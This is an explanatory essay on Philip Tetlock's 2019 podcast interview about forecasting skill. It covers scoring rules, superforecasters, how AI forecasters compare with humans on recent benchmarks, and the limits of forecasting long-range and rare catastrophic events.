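# Philip Tetlock's 2019 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: forecasting and existential risk

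## The 2019 interview and the research on forecasting skill behind it

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has spent some forty years collecting predictions about politics and economics and checking them against what happened. He does this mainly through forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. He calls the most accurate of these people superforecasters. In June 2019 he discussed this work for two hours with Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to use their careers to tackle large global problems. They talked about what makes forecasters accurate and where Tetlock expected their skill to fail, namely in predicting the distant future, very rare catastrophes and sudden breaks in history. People who worry about existential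 risk, the risk of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, need forecasts of this kind.

Wiblin recorded the conversation in San Francisco at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who want to use evidence to do as much good as possible. 80,000 Hours released it on 28 June as episode 60 of its podcast, with a full transcript titled *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Tetlock had already spoken on the show for an hour in 2017, and Wiblin began by listing his reasons for inviting him back. One reason was that people who want to prepare for advanced AI need to know roughly what it will be able to do and when, and Wiblin thought Tetlock's lessons offered the best available chance of a sensible estimate. Another was that it is hard to find anything a person can change today that will reliably improve the world for centuries,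 and Wiblin thought a general improvement in foresight was a good guess.

### From Cold War experts to the Good Judgment Project

The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the research to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next. Tetlock gave Wiblin the example of Ronald Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union. Conservatives and liberals had opposite expectations of where it would lead, but after the Cold War ended, both explained the outcome in a way that left their views intact.

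Vague language makes this easy. Tetlock says a pundit's warning of a "distinct possibility" of war could mean a probability anywhere from about 20% to 80%. He asked experts for numerical probabilities instead, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In the book's best-known contrast, foxes, who draw on many ideas, forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea.

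After US agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, the intelligence community wanted to avoid a repeat. Its research agency, IARPA, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments, and from 2011 to 2015 Tetlock co-led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Its forecasters estimated probabilities for questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone or what Russia would do in Crimea. In the notes to the 2017 episode, 80,000 Hours credited the project with beating everyone else in the competition, including thousands of intelligence staff with access to classified information. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described the project in *Superforecasting* (2015), which became a bestseller.

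Winning did not lead to wide adoption. Tetlock asked Wiblin to imagine an analyst who has spent forty years becoming a leading China specialist and then learns that 25-year-olds predict Chinese politics better. He did not expect such people to welcome tournaments, and he thought the intelligence community might well drop its own.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A good forecaster needs both calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. They have good resolution if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't, rather than giving every event the average probability. Tetlock told Wiblin that resolution is "every bit as important as calibration".

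He explained the difference with rain in Seattle. Suppose it rains there on 60% of days. A forecaster who says 60% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A helpful forecaster says 95% on some mornings and 5% on others, and is usually right.

The Brier score rewards both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

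In Seattle, the forecaster who always says 60% scores 0.16 on wet days and 0.36 on dry ones. The average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, barely better than permanent indecision. Now take someone who says only 95% or 5% and is well calibrated, so that one call in twenty goes wrong. That person averages 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. Both forecasters have perfect calibration, so the whole improvement comes from resolution. The general formula is

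average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the base rate, the frequency of the event in comparable cases. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happen. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. The last term, 0.24 in Seattle, is the same for everybody.

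Bold forecasts are risky because a 95% forecast that fails gets a penalty of 0.9025, compared with 0.36 for a 60% forecast. Some critics of *Expert Political Judgment* therefore suspected that the foxes were well calibrated only because they were timid, or "chickens", as Tetlock put it. He checked and found that the foxes did give more moderate probabilities, but they also beat the hedgehogs on resolution, which a timid forecaster could not have done.

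### Where the accuracy came from

Some of Wiblin's hardest questions came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who had reviewed Tetlock's findings for the research group AI Impacts. In one, Wiblin asked whether Tetlock still agreed with a breakdown on an old page of the Good Judgment Project's website. According to that page, 40% of the project's gains in accuracy came from spotting talented forecasters, 10% from training, 10% from putting people in teams, and 25% from algorithms that combine many forecasts into one.

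Tetlock broadly accepted these figures, calling them "stylized facts", and gave the baseline as the unweighted average of ordinary forecasters. The 40% is the advantage of superforecasters who already work in teams with one another, so it includes some benefit from teamwork. The project's algorithms relied heavily on the most recent forecasts of the best forecasters, so part of their success came from identifying talent. Tetlock thought 25% was about right for what the algorithms add when superforecasters are excluded. Adding the four figures together therefore counts some of the same accuracy twice.

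Training improved forecasts by 6% to 12% in each of four years. The course, called Champs Know, covered base rates, the search for information, and a little calibration practice. It also taught people to update with likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more likely a piece of news is if the event will happen than if it won't. For example, a forecaster who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and sees news that is twice as likely if the event will happen should move to odds of 2 to 4, or 33%. Tetlock could not attribute the gains to any one part of the course, because his team was trying to win a tournament and included everything that might help. Identifying which parts helped takes careful experiments afterwards.

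He also corrected his own book. *Superforecasting* names "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, as the strongest predictor of who becomes a superforecaster, about three times as powerful as intelligence. Kokotajlo had looked for a definition and found none. Tetlock answered that people's own reports of this attitude predict little, but that how often they make small changes to their forecasts does predict accuracy. This is a much more modest claim, about a habit that can be counted. He added that the comparison was unfair to intelligence because nearly all the volunteers were clever, so their test scores varied little, and that intelligence would probably matter more in a random sample of the public. *Small Steps to Accuracy: Incremental Belief Updaters Are Better Forecasters*, a 2020 paper by Pavel Atanasov, Tetlock and others, also focuses on the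 behaviour rather than the attitude.

The most delicate of the project's methods was extremizing, which means pushing the group's average forecast towards 0 or 1. Wiblin gave the standard example, in which ten people each say 80% but the right answer may be 90%, because each person knows only part of what the group knows and hedges accordingly. One common way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power. Raising odds of 4 to 1 (80%) to the power 1.585 gives 9 to 1 (90%). Listeners had asked Wiblin whether extremizing was just a gamble that made both first and last place more likely.

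Extremizing a forecast from 80% to 90% improves its Brier score by 0.03 (from 0.04 to 0.01) if the event happens, and worsens it by 0.17 (from 0.64 to 0.81) if it doesn't. So this change improves the score on average only if events that the group puts at 80% happen more than 85% of the time. Tetlock said extremizing had worked "remarkably well" in IARPA's tournaments, although its output often looked alarmingly bold to him. But he tied that success to the questions IARPA asked between 2011 and 2015, and agreed that in a more volatile world extremizing could make a forecaster "crash and burn". He said the best versions adjust for diversity within the crowd, and make forecasts more extreme when people who usually disagree start to agree.

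### How fine the skill is, and how fast it shows

In the interview, Tetlock said the best forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty, which on an even scale means steps of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. He did not make the claim, which appears in the 80,000 Hours show notes, that with the right mindset and training people can learn to tell a 56% chance from a 57% chance.

He took that figure from work with the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and others, published as *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), according to Tetlock's *Vita*. Sampling arithmetic also supports Tetlock over the show notes. If a class of events happens 56% of the time, it would take about 39,000 such events to show, by a margin of two standard errors, that a forecaster who says 56% beats one who says 57%. Separating 56% from 66% would take about 400. Tetlock spoke of "hundreds"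 of events in his tournaments, so he could hope to detect steps of ten points but not of one. Ten to 15 levels is still a good deal better than three (no, maybe, yes), which the psychologist Amos Tversky used to joke were all people had.

Luck also makes superforecasters slow to find. Wiblin passed on his friend Danny Hernandez's point that their judgment would be more useful if they could be identified quickly and cheaply. Tetlock's method had been to run tournaments for two years and see whose scores fell back toward the average. He thought a short test was worth trying and might work if it measured resolution as well as calibration. By 2025, Atanasov, the economist Ezra Karger and Tetlock had reported progress on the general problem in a *Management Science* paper, *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*.

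### Machines against superforecasters

In the 2019 interview, Tetlock told Wiblin that even crude rules such as "predict no change" do pretty well over short periods, and that some superforecasters run their own computer simulations. He thought machine learning might help predict the growth rates of rich countries, which have long statistical series. It would struggle with the Syrian civil war, North Korea or Brexit, where base rates are hard to establish and there is too little data to train on. He considered such questions very hard for humans and perhaps impossible for machines, so geopolitical analysts might keep their jobs longer than loan officers.

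That was a reasonable view of systems that learn from tables of past cases. Large language models get around the obstacle because they can draw on text. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes an AI agent that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. In 2025 he had written that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and by August 2026 he thought they were close. (He works with the company that makes the agent.)

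The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute. Tetlock co-wrote the paper that introduced it. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction platforms. These are generally closer to the kind Tetlock had in mind.

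The humans' lead shrank quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and projected parity for late 2026. In April 2026 the gap on market questions was still wide, at 0.039 against 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' predictions.

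Three months later the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters kept a nominal lead overall, but the p-value for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the humans. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The AI company Lightning Rod, in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, reported that the superforecasters scored 69.3 that month and its own fourth-placed model scored 67.7, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect foresight.

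Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison within weeks. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, so ForecastBench measured them without two of their main advantages, judging by what Tetlock told Wiblin about teams and small, frequent updates. Good Judgment also complained that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

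It also objected that a model can score well by copying good market prices, without any judgment of its own. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. However, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August and found that none reliably beat the price, including the human superforecasters. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

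The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human baseline by comparing a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters in the same season. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. The figures up to spring 2026 are from Metaculus, and the newest is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
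|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given (p = 0.935) |

Until mid-2025 these results fit Tetlock's prediction very well, and the bots were, if anything, falling further behind. Then almost the whole gap closed within a year. The best people are still ahead of any single bot. In Wilson's individual ranking for summer 2026, professionals took the top four places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

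So Tetlock's expectation held for about six years and then failed, at least for short-term yes-or-no questions about world events, the main type of question in the IARPA tournaments. Good Judgment maintains that humans still have an advantage where data is sparse and conditions are changing fast. That may be true, but ForecastBench's leaderboard can't settle it. According to Good Judgment, some of the benchmark's market questions are of this kind and others are closer to data questions, and the leaderboard gives one market score for all of them.

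There is better evidence that AI systems are weak on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these in about late 2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below top superforecasters on such questions.

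## Whether forecasting skill extends to unique and distant events

When Tetlock was starting out, he tried to recruit William Safire, a *New York Times* columnist who ran his own forecasting contest, Office Pool. Safire thought Tetlock's tournament was a pretty dumb idea, partly because forecasters would have to give probabilities for events he considered unique. Safire was a stickler for language and took "unique" to mean one of a kind. An event with no comparable cases has no base rate, so on this view a probability has nothing to describe. This doubt is much older than forecasting tournaments. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who held it.

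Tetlock told Wiblin that he kept hearing this objection from extremely smart people. He answers it by turning it into an experiment:

1. Take the events that critics call unique, such as Brexit or a Greek exit from the eurozone, and put them in one set called "allegedly unique events".
2. Ask people for a probability for each event, and wait for the outcomes.
3. Check whether the forecasts are well calibrated, and whether the people who do well keep doing well.
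4. If so, the events weren't so unique after all, and probabilities for them mean something.

According to Tetlock, the best forecasters were pretty well calibrated over hundreds of unique events, and their scores didn't fall back much toward the average, as they would have if they had just been lucky.

It may seem odd that anyone can score a forecast of a one-off event, since nobody ever learns what its true probability was. But nobody needs to. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected Brier score is

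*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so people whose probabilities are closer to the truth get better scores on average. Luck can easily decide who scores better on one question, but it matters less over a hundred questions. Aldous (2021) likewise writes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that more accurate forecasters will probably score better in a tournament, whatever the unknown true probabilities are.

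This is a good answer to Safire for the kind of event IARPA asked about. Anyone with money in Greek banks would rather listen to a forecaster whose 30% events happen 30% of the time, even if "a 30% chance of Greek exit" describes the forecaster and not Greece, as Safire could still insist.

Tetlock's test of forecasting skill doesn't extend to events that have never happened, because it needs a set of events in which some occur and some don't, and nobody can assemble such a set for human extinction. A forecaster who is well calibrated at 30% and 70% may still be unable to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said he could do little better than "somewhere between .0001 and .9999" when estimating the probability of intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way. He thinks uniqueness comes in degrees. Base rates are easy to find for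 loan applicants, harder for civil wars, and harder still for some other kinds of crisis.

### Beckstead's argument and the deck of cards

Distance in time is a separate problem. The night before the interview, Wiblin had dinner with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought Tetlock was too pessimistic about forecasts over decades or even centuries. The argument Wiblin passed on goes roughly like this:

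1. Superforecasters beat other people on almost every subject that anyone has tested.
2. They can't be experts on all those subjects, so their advantage must come largely from how they think.
3. The same ways of thinking should help with distant questions as well as near ones.
4. So it is reasonable to expect superforecasters to keep some advantage over decades, even though nobody has the data yet.

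Tetlock accepted the first two steps. His best forecasters had worked on questions about Arctic sea ice, Colombian narco-terrorism, and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields, and he said nobody has expertise in more than one or two such topics. He doubted the third step because the effects of chance compound over time.

To explain, Tetlock borrowed a question from Persi Diaconis, a statistician and magician at Stanford, about how many times you have to shuffle a new deck of cards before all the information in its original order is gone. Tetlock guessed five or six, which 80,000 Hours corrected to seven in the transcript. *Trailing the Dovetail Shuffle to its Lair* (Bayer and Diaconis, 1992) proved that it takes about 1.5 × log₂ *n* shuffles to mix *n* cards, give or take a few depending on how thorough the mixing has to be. For 52 cards the formula gives 8.6, and seven is the usual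 rule of thumb.

The proof relies on counting "rising sequences", which are runs of consecutive cards that still appear in the right order, perhaps with other cards in between. A new deck is a single rising sequence. A riffle shuffle cuts the deck in two and interleaves the halves, so it can at most double the number of rising sequences. After four shuffles there are at most 16, whereas a random deck has 26 or 27 on average, so a careful observer can still tell that the deck started out in order. After a few more shuffles, the observer can no longer tell reliably.

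Forecasting skill can't help when even the best possible forecast is barely better than chance. A brilliant card player, for example, is no better than a child at guessing the top card of a well-shuffled deck. Tetlock did not think the world gets a full shuffle every day or even every year, and he said history has "substantial pockets of stability". But forecasts eventually reach the point where skill can't help, and he said he didn't know exactly how fast this happens. He guessed that superforecasters might have some advantage at five to ten years, that it would keep shrinking, and that they wouldn't do a very good job a generation out.

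### Which things stay predictable

Comparing history to a shuffled deck is helpful, but some parts of history get shuffled much more slowly than others. Su's *Seven Shuffles* explains that even for real cards, the analysis depends on how one measures the distance from randomness.

Wiblin made a similar point with examples. Nobody can name the British prime minister fifty years from now, though a forecaster might say a little about which party will be in power. Predicting when AI will transform society is very hard, but the long record of computing trends might allow useful forecasts of computer power even 50 or 100 years ahead. Tetlock said "for some things, yes", and asked whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was still alive. Wiblin replied that it had slowed, and that people had expected this for engineering reasons. That supports his case, since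 it means experts sometimes know when a trend will change. But forecasting computer power is very different from forecasting what the computers will do, and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress even over a few years.

As an extreme case, Tetlock said he believed astronomers who predict that the sun will go supernova in three or four billion years. Astronomers don't predict this, because the sun is too light to explode as a supernova. It will instead swell into a red giant in about five billion years. Tetlock's point still holds, since a few simple physical laws determine what happens to the sun.

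Nuclear weapons are a more instructive case because people could foresee them but not when they would arrive. Tetlock said hardly anyone was thinking about the bomb until about 1930. In August 1939, about six years before the first explosion, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about it. Tetlock thought competition between states would have produced the bomb eventually, but that without the Second World War it might have taken another 20 or 30 years, which is a very large margin of error for someone planning ahead.

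Tetlock's best example of pure chance came from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In a passage from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the economics site Econlib (2011) quotes, Kahneman writes that just before conception there was a fifty-fifty chance that Hitler would be female. The same was true of Stalin and Mao, so the chance of three girls was 1/8. Tetlock added that the chance of three boys was also 1/8, so the history that happened was no more likely beforehand than one in which all three were girls. He thought no girl born at that time could have risen to lead the Nazi Party or the Soviet or Chinese Communist Party.

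Econlib objects that Kahneman drastically understates the role of luck. That seems right, because a different sperm cell would have produced a different person even if the child had still been a boy. The more serious objection is that someone else would have filled the role. Germany had lost a war, signed a humiliating treaty and gone through the Depression, and perhaps another extremist would have taken advantage. Wiblin found this implausible for Hitler, since Britain had no such resurgence of the far right. He found it more plausible for Stalin, because the Soviet party tended to promote brutal people. (Tetlock remarked that Trotsky "wasn't exactly a nice guy" either.)

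Even if Kahneman is right, his example limits only forecasts made before the three men were born, more than forty years before each of them took power. By 1930 everyone who followed German politics knew about Hitler. So the example supports Tetlock's pessimism about forecasting a generation or more ahead, but has little bearing on forecasts for the next ten years. Tetlock also conceded that nobody knows how common such butterfly effects are.

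### What older forecasts reveal

Tetlock had been more pessimistic in *Superforecasting*, where he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out, apart from the "excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. He added that the accuracy of the experts in his early research had "declined toward chance five years out".

Luke Muehlhauser checked that last claim in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, which funded some of Tetlock's research. The decline was smaller than he had assumed, though it started from a low level. By the scores in *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes one to two years ahead, and about 13% at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. For non-specialists, the share fell from about 14% to 13%.

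Muehlhauser also reproduced a chart from an unpublished Good Judgment Project report, which is the closest thing to direct evidence for Beckstead's view. The chart shows roughly how often people were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. That is correct, but drawing conclusions about several decades from about one year of data takes a lot of extrapolation.

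He then looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but learned very little from it. Most forecasters gave no probabilities. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). But it is hard to judge how impressive such a close forecast is without a simple forecasting rule to compare it with.

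Open Philanthropy commissioned a study with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts, but later advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would *first* happen. In 1975, for example, someone correctly described the deep-space antennas that would be operating in 1985, but the study scored the forecast as 13 years off because the same antennas were already there in 1972.

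### The 25-year study

Tetlock had some better data of his own from a sideline to *Expert Political Judgment*, in which he asked people in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. The last of these came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

They chose two things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance: whether a country would openly declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test, and whether its borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, and 34 people answered both kinds in 1997. Specialists were people who said they had worked or written on the subject. There were four on nuclear weapons in 1988, and eleven on nuclear weapons and nine on borders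 in 1997. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

Each participant estimated the probability of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The table shows the average Brier scores and the score for always forecasting the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Base rate of change | Always forecasting the base rate | Specialists | Others |
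|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. Calibration was almost the same in both groups, and nearly all of the difference came from resolution. In 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. When specialists put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

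On borders, specialists and the others did about equally well, averaging 0.097 and 0.092. Errors on borders also grew 2.5 times faster with the forecast horizon than errors on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody understands as well what makes countries break up. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

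The nuclear results are better than Tetlock led Wiblin to expect. The specialists' lead did not shrink between 10 and 25 years, and at 25 years they still had half the error of someone who knew the base rate. But the evidence is thin. The result depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries that went nuclear. The statistical tests use 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but most countries appear six times, so there are far fewer than 126 independent cases.

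The answer scale was also too coarse for rare events. It went up in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told respondents to round down to zero any probability closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and nobody can tell whether a given zero meant 4% or impossible.

Researchers also cannot rerun history to see how often an event would have happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No such weapons were used, so the specialists scored better. If they had been used, the specialists would have scored worse, and the researchers would have concluded that experts were complacent.

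Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On borders, both groups would do no better than a constant 50% forecast just after 50 years, while on nuclear weapons both would still beat it after 100. Beating a constant 50% is weak evidence of skill, because always forecasting "no change" does so whenever change happens less than a quarter of the time, as it did at every horizon in the study.

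These results don't test Beckstead's claim directly, because no superforecasters took part. Tetlock only began to identify them in the IARPA tournaments, more than a decade after the second round of questions. The study compared people who knew a subject with educated people who didn't, while Beckstead's argument is about generalists with a proven record. Such generalists might have matched the specialists on nuclear questions, or beaten everyone on questions about borders, where knowing the subject didn't help.

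## How to judge probabilities of rare catastrophes

Superforecasters made their reputation on questions of medium difficulty. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that IARPA's tournaments asked about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. Their example of a bad tournament question is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. Nearly everyone would answer correctly, so the question can't be used to identify good forecasters. Most questions about existential risk have the same problem, even though they cover longer periods.

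In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tetlock said that tournaments reward people for telling apart probabilities between about 5% and 95%. Forecasters gain almost nothing by distinguishing one in 100,000 from one in a billion, although the first risk is 10,000 times as large. This is because the Brier score gives a forecast *f* an extra penalty of (*f* − *p*)² on average when the true chance is *p*. If the true chance is one in 100,000, forecasting one in a billion adds a penalty of about 0.0000000001. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, a hundred million times as much.

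The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to small probabilities. The penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite penalty. The average cost of an error is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is one in 100,000. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who says one in a billion has an expected penalty of about 0.00008, compared with giving the true probability. The expected penalty for saying 60% when the true probability is 50% is about 0.02, only 250 times as much. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for this reason.

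But these are long-run averages, and a tournament can score forecasters only on what happens while it runs. Suppose it has 1,000 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of one in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that none of the events happens, and if none does, a forecaster who said one in a billion scores better under either rule than one who correctly said one in 100,000. Logarithmic scoring would penalize the first forecaster severely if an event did happen, but it doesn't make an event more likely to happen during the tournament. Tetlock said that events expected once in 300,000 or 400,000 years require "a lot of patience from the research sponsors".

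Forecasters also need a way to express small probabilities. The 25-year study used a coarse answer scale, and Tetlock and colleagues had to replace every zero with 1% to calculate logarithmic scores, which erased any distinction below 1%. Karger and colleagues propose letting forecasters name the death toll they think has a given chance, such as 1% or 0.1%.

Wiblin worried about the same kind of rounding in everyday thinking. He often met people who considered a global catastrophe unlikely and concluded that it wasn't worth working on, as if 1% were zero. He said a 3% risk might deserve three times as much attention as a 1% risk, and a 1% risk ten times as much as a 0.1% risk. Tetlock agreed, and cited the 1979 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People either ignore very small probabilities or greatly overweight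 them, depending on how vivid the danger is. Karger and colleagues add that asking about a tiny risk can make it vivid, so a survey about extinction may inflate the estimates it collects.

When Wiblin asked Tetlock which of his findings was most likely to be wrong, Tetlock said that at a historical discontinuity, "I'm not sure there are superforecasters." He added that this is when people need them most. In 1910 virtually nobody predicted the First World War, and certainly not how deadly it would be. Tetlock suggested that people who are very worried about missing a danger could ask for warnings at lower probabilities, much as venture capitalists fund many long shots to avoid missing the next Google.

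Some scholars would go further and change the scoring rule to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. Karger and colleagues reject this, I think rightly, because forecasters would then have a reason to report numbers they don't believe. It is better for forecasters to give honest probabilities and for policymakers to decide how small a risk they are willing to ignore.

### Coherence checks

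Tetlock told Wiblin that he had some partial remedies for the problem of tiny probabilities, but no solution. One is to check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, which doesn't require waiting to see what happens. If you think you are more likely to die in a car accident than to die of any cause, you have made a mistake. Similarly, a war somewhere in the world can't be less likely than a war in one region.

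People also find it hard to add up risk over time. If an event has probability *f* each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 1% risk each year gives a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4% over a century. People who mistakenly add the yearly risks get 100%, and those who average them get 1%.

In the 25-year study, forecasts for 10 and 25 years differed from this formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by 10. When people gave a risk of 10% or more for the first five years, their forecasts for longer periods usually rose too slowly. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and had the best scores, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest that coherent forecasters are also more accurate. This evidence is weak because expertise had no statistically significant effect on coherence when they analysed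 both subjects together (p = 0.31).

Departing from the formula isn't always a mistake. Suppose you think the yearly risk of some disaster is either zero or 2%, with equal probability. Your estimate for next year is 1%, but your estimate for the century is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 43%. These estimates are coherent, because a few decades without the disaster would be evidence that the risk is zero.

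Forecasts of nuclear war show the uses and limits of coherence checks. In 1997, Tetlock asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares the average answers with what the formula gives if the 10-year risk stays constant.

| Horizon | Specialists | Constant risk | Others | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
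| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages fit a constant risk quite well, while the other group's averages rise much too slowly. Averaging may explain part of the slow rise. If people disagree about the yearly risk, their average rises more slowly than the formula would give, even when each person's estimates follow it exactly. The check can detect inconsistent estimates, but a good fit doesn't make 40% the right answer for the century. Someone who says 0.01% a year and 1% a century is just as consistent.

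### Question clusters and conditional trees

Forecasters can look for earlier events that would change the probability of the catastrophe, which gives them evidence from the world rather than from logic. Tetlock calls a set of questions about such events a Bayesian question cluster. Each question should be closely related to the long-term outcome but not to the other questions, so that it adds new information.

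The events must also have a reasonable chance of happening. Karger and colleagues say that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction, but they put its probability below one in 100,000. A skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few sailors is far more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would hardly change the long-term risk. They want questions about events between these two extremes.

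A conditional tree arranges the questions in order, and forecasters estimate the probability of each event given the earlier ones. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers about AI. The first question is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. The next is whether annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045, and the last is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their explanation implies that the higher risks belong to the branch with strong AI, which gives this tree:

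| AI passes the programming test | Chance of fast growth | Risk with fast growth | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| No (50%) | 10% | 5% | 1% |

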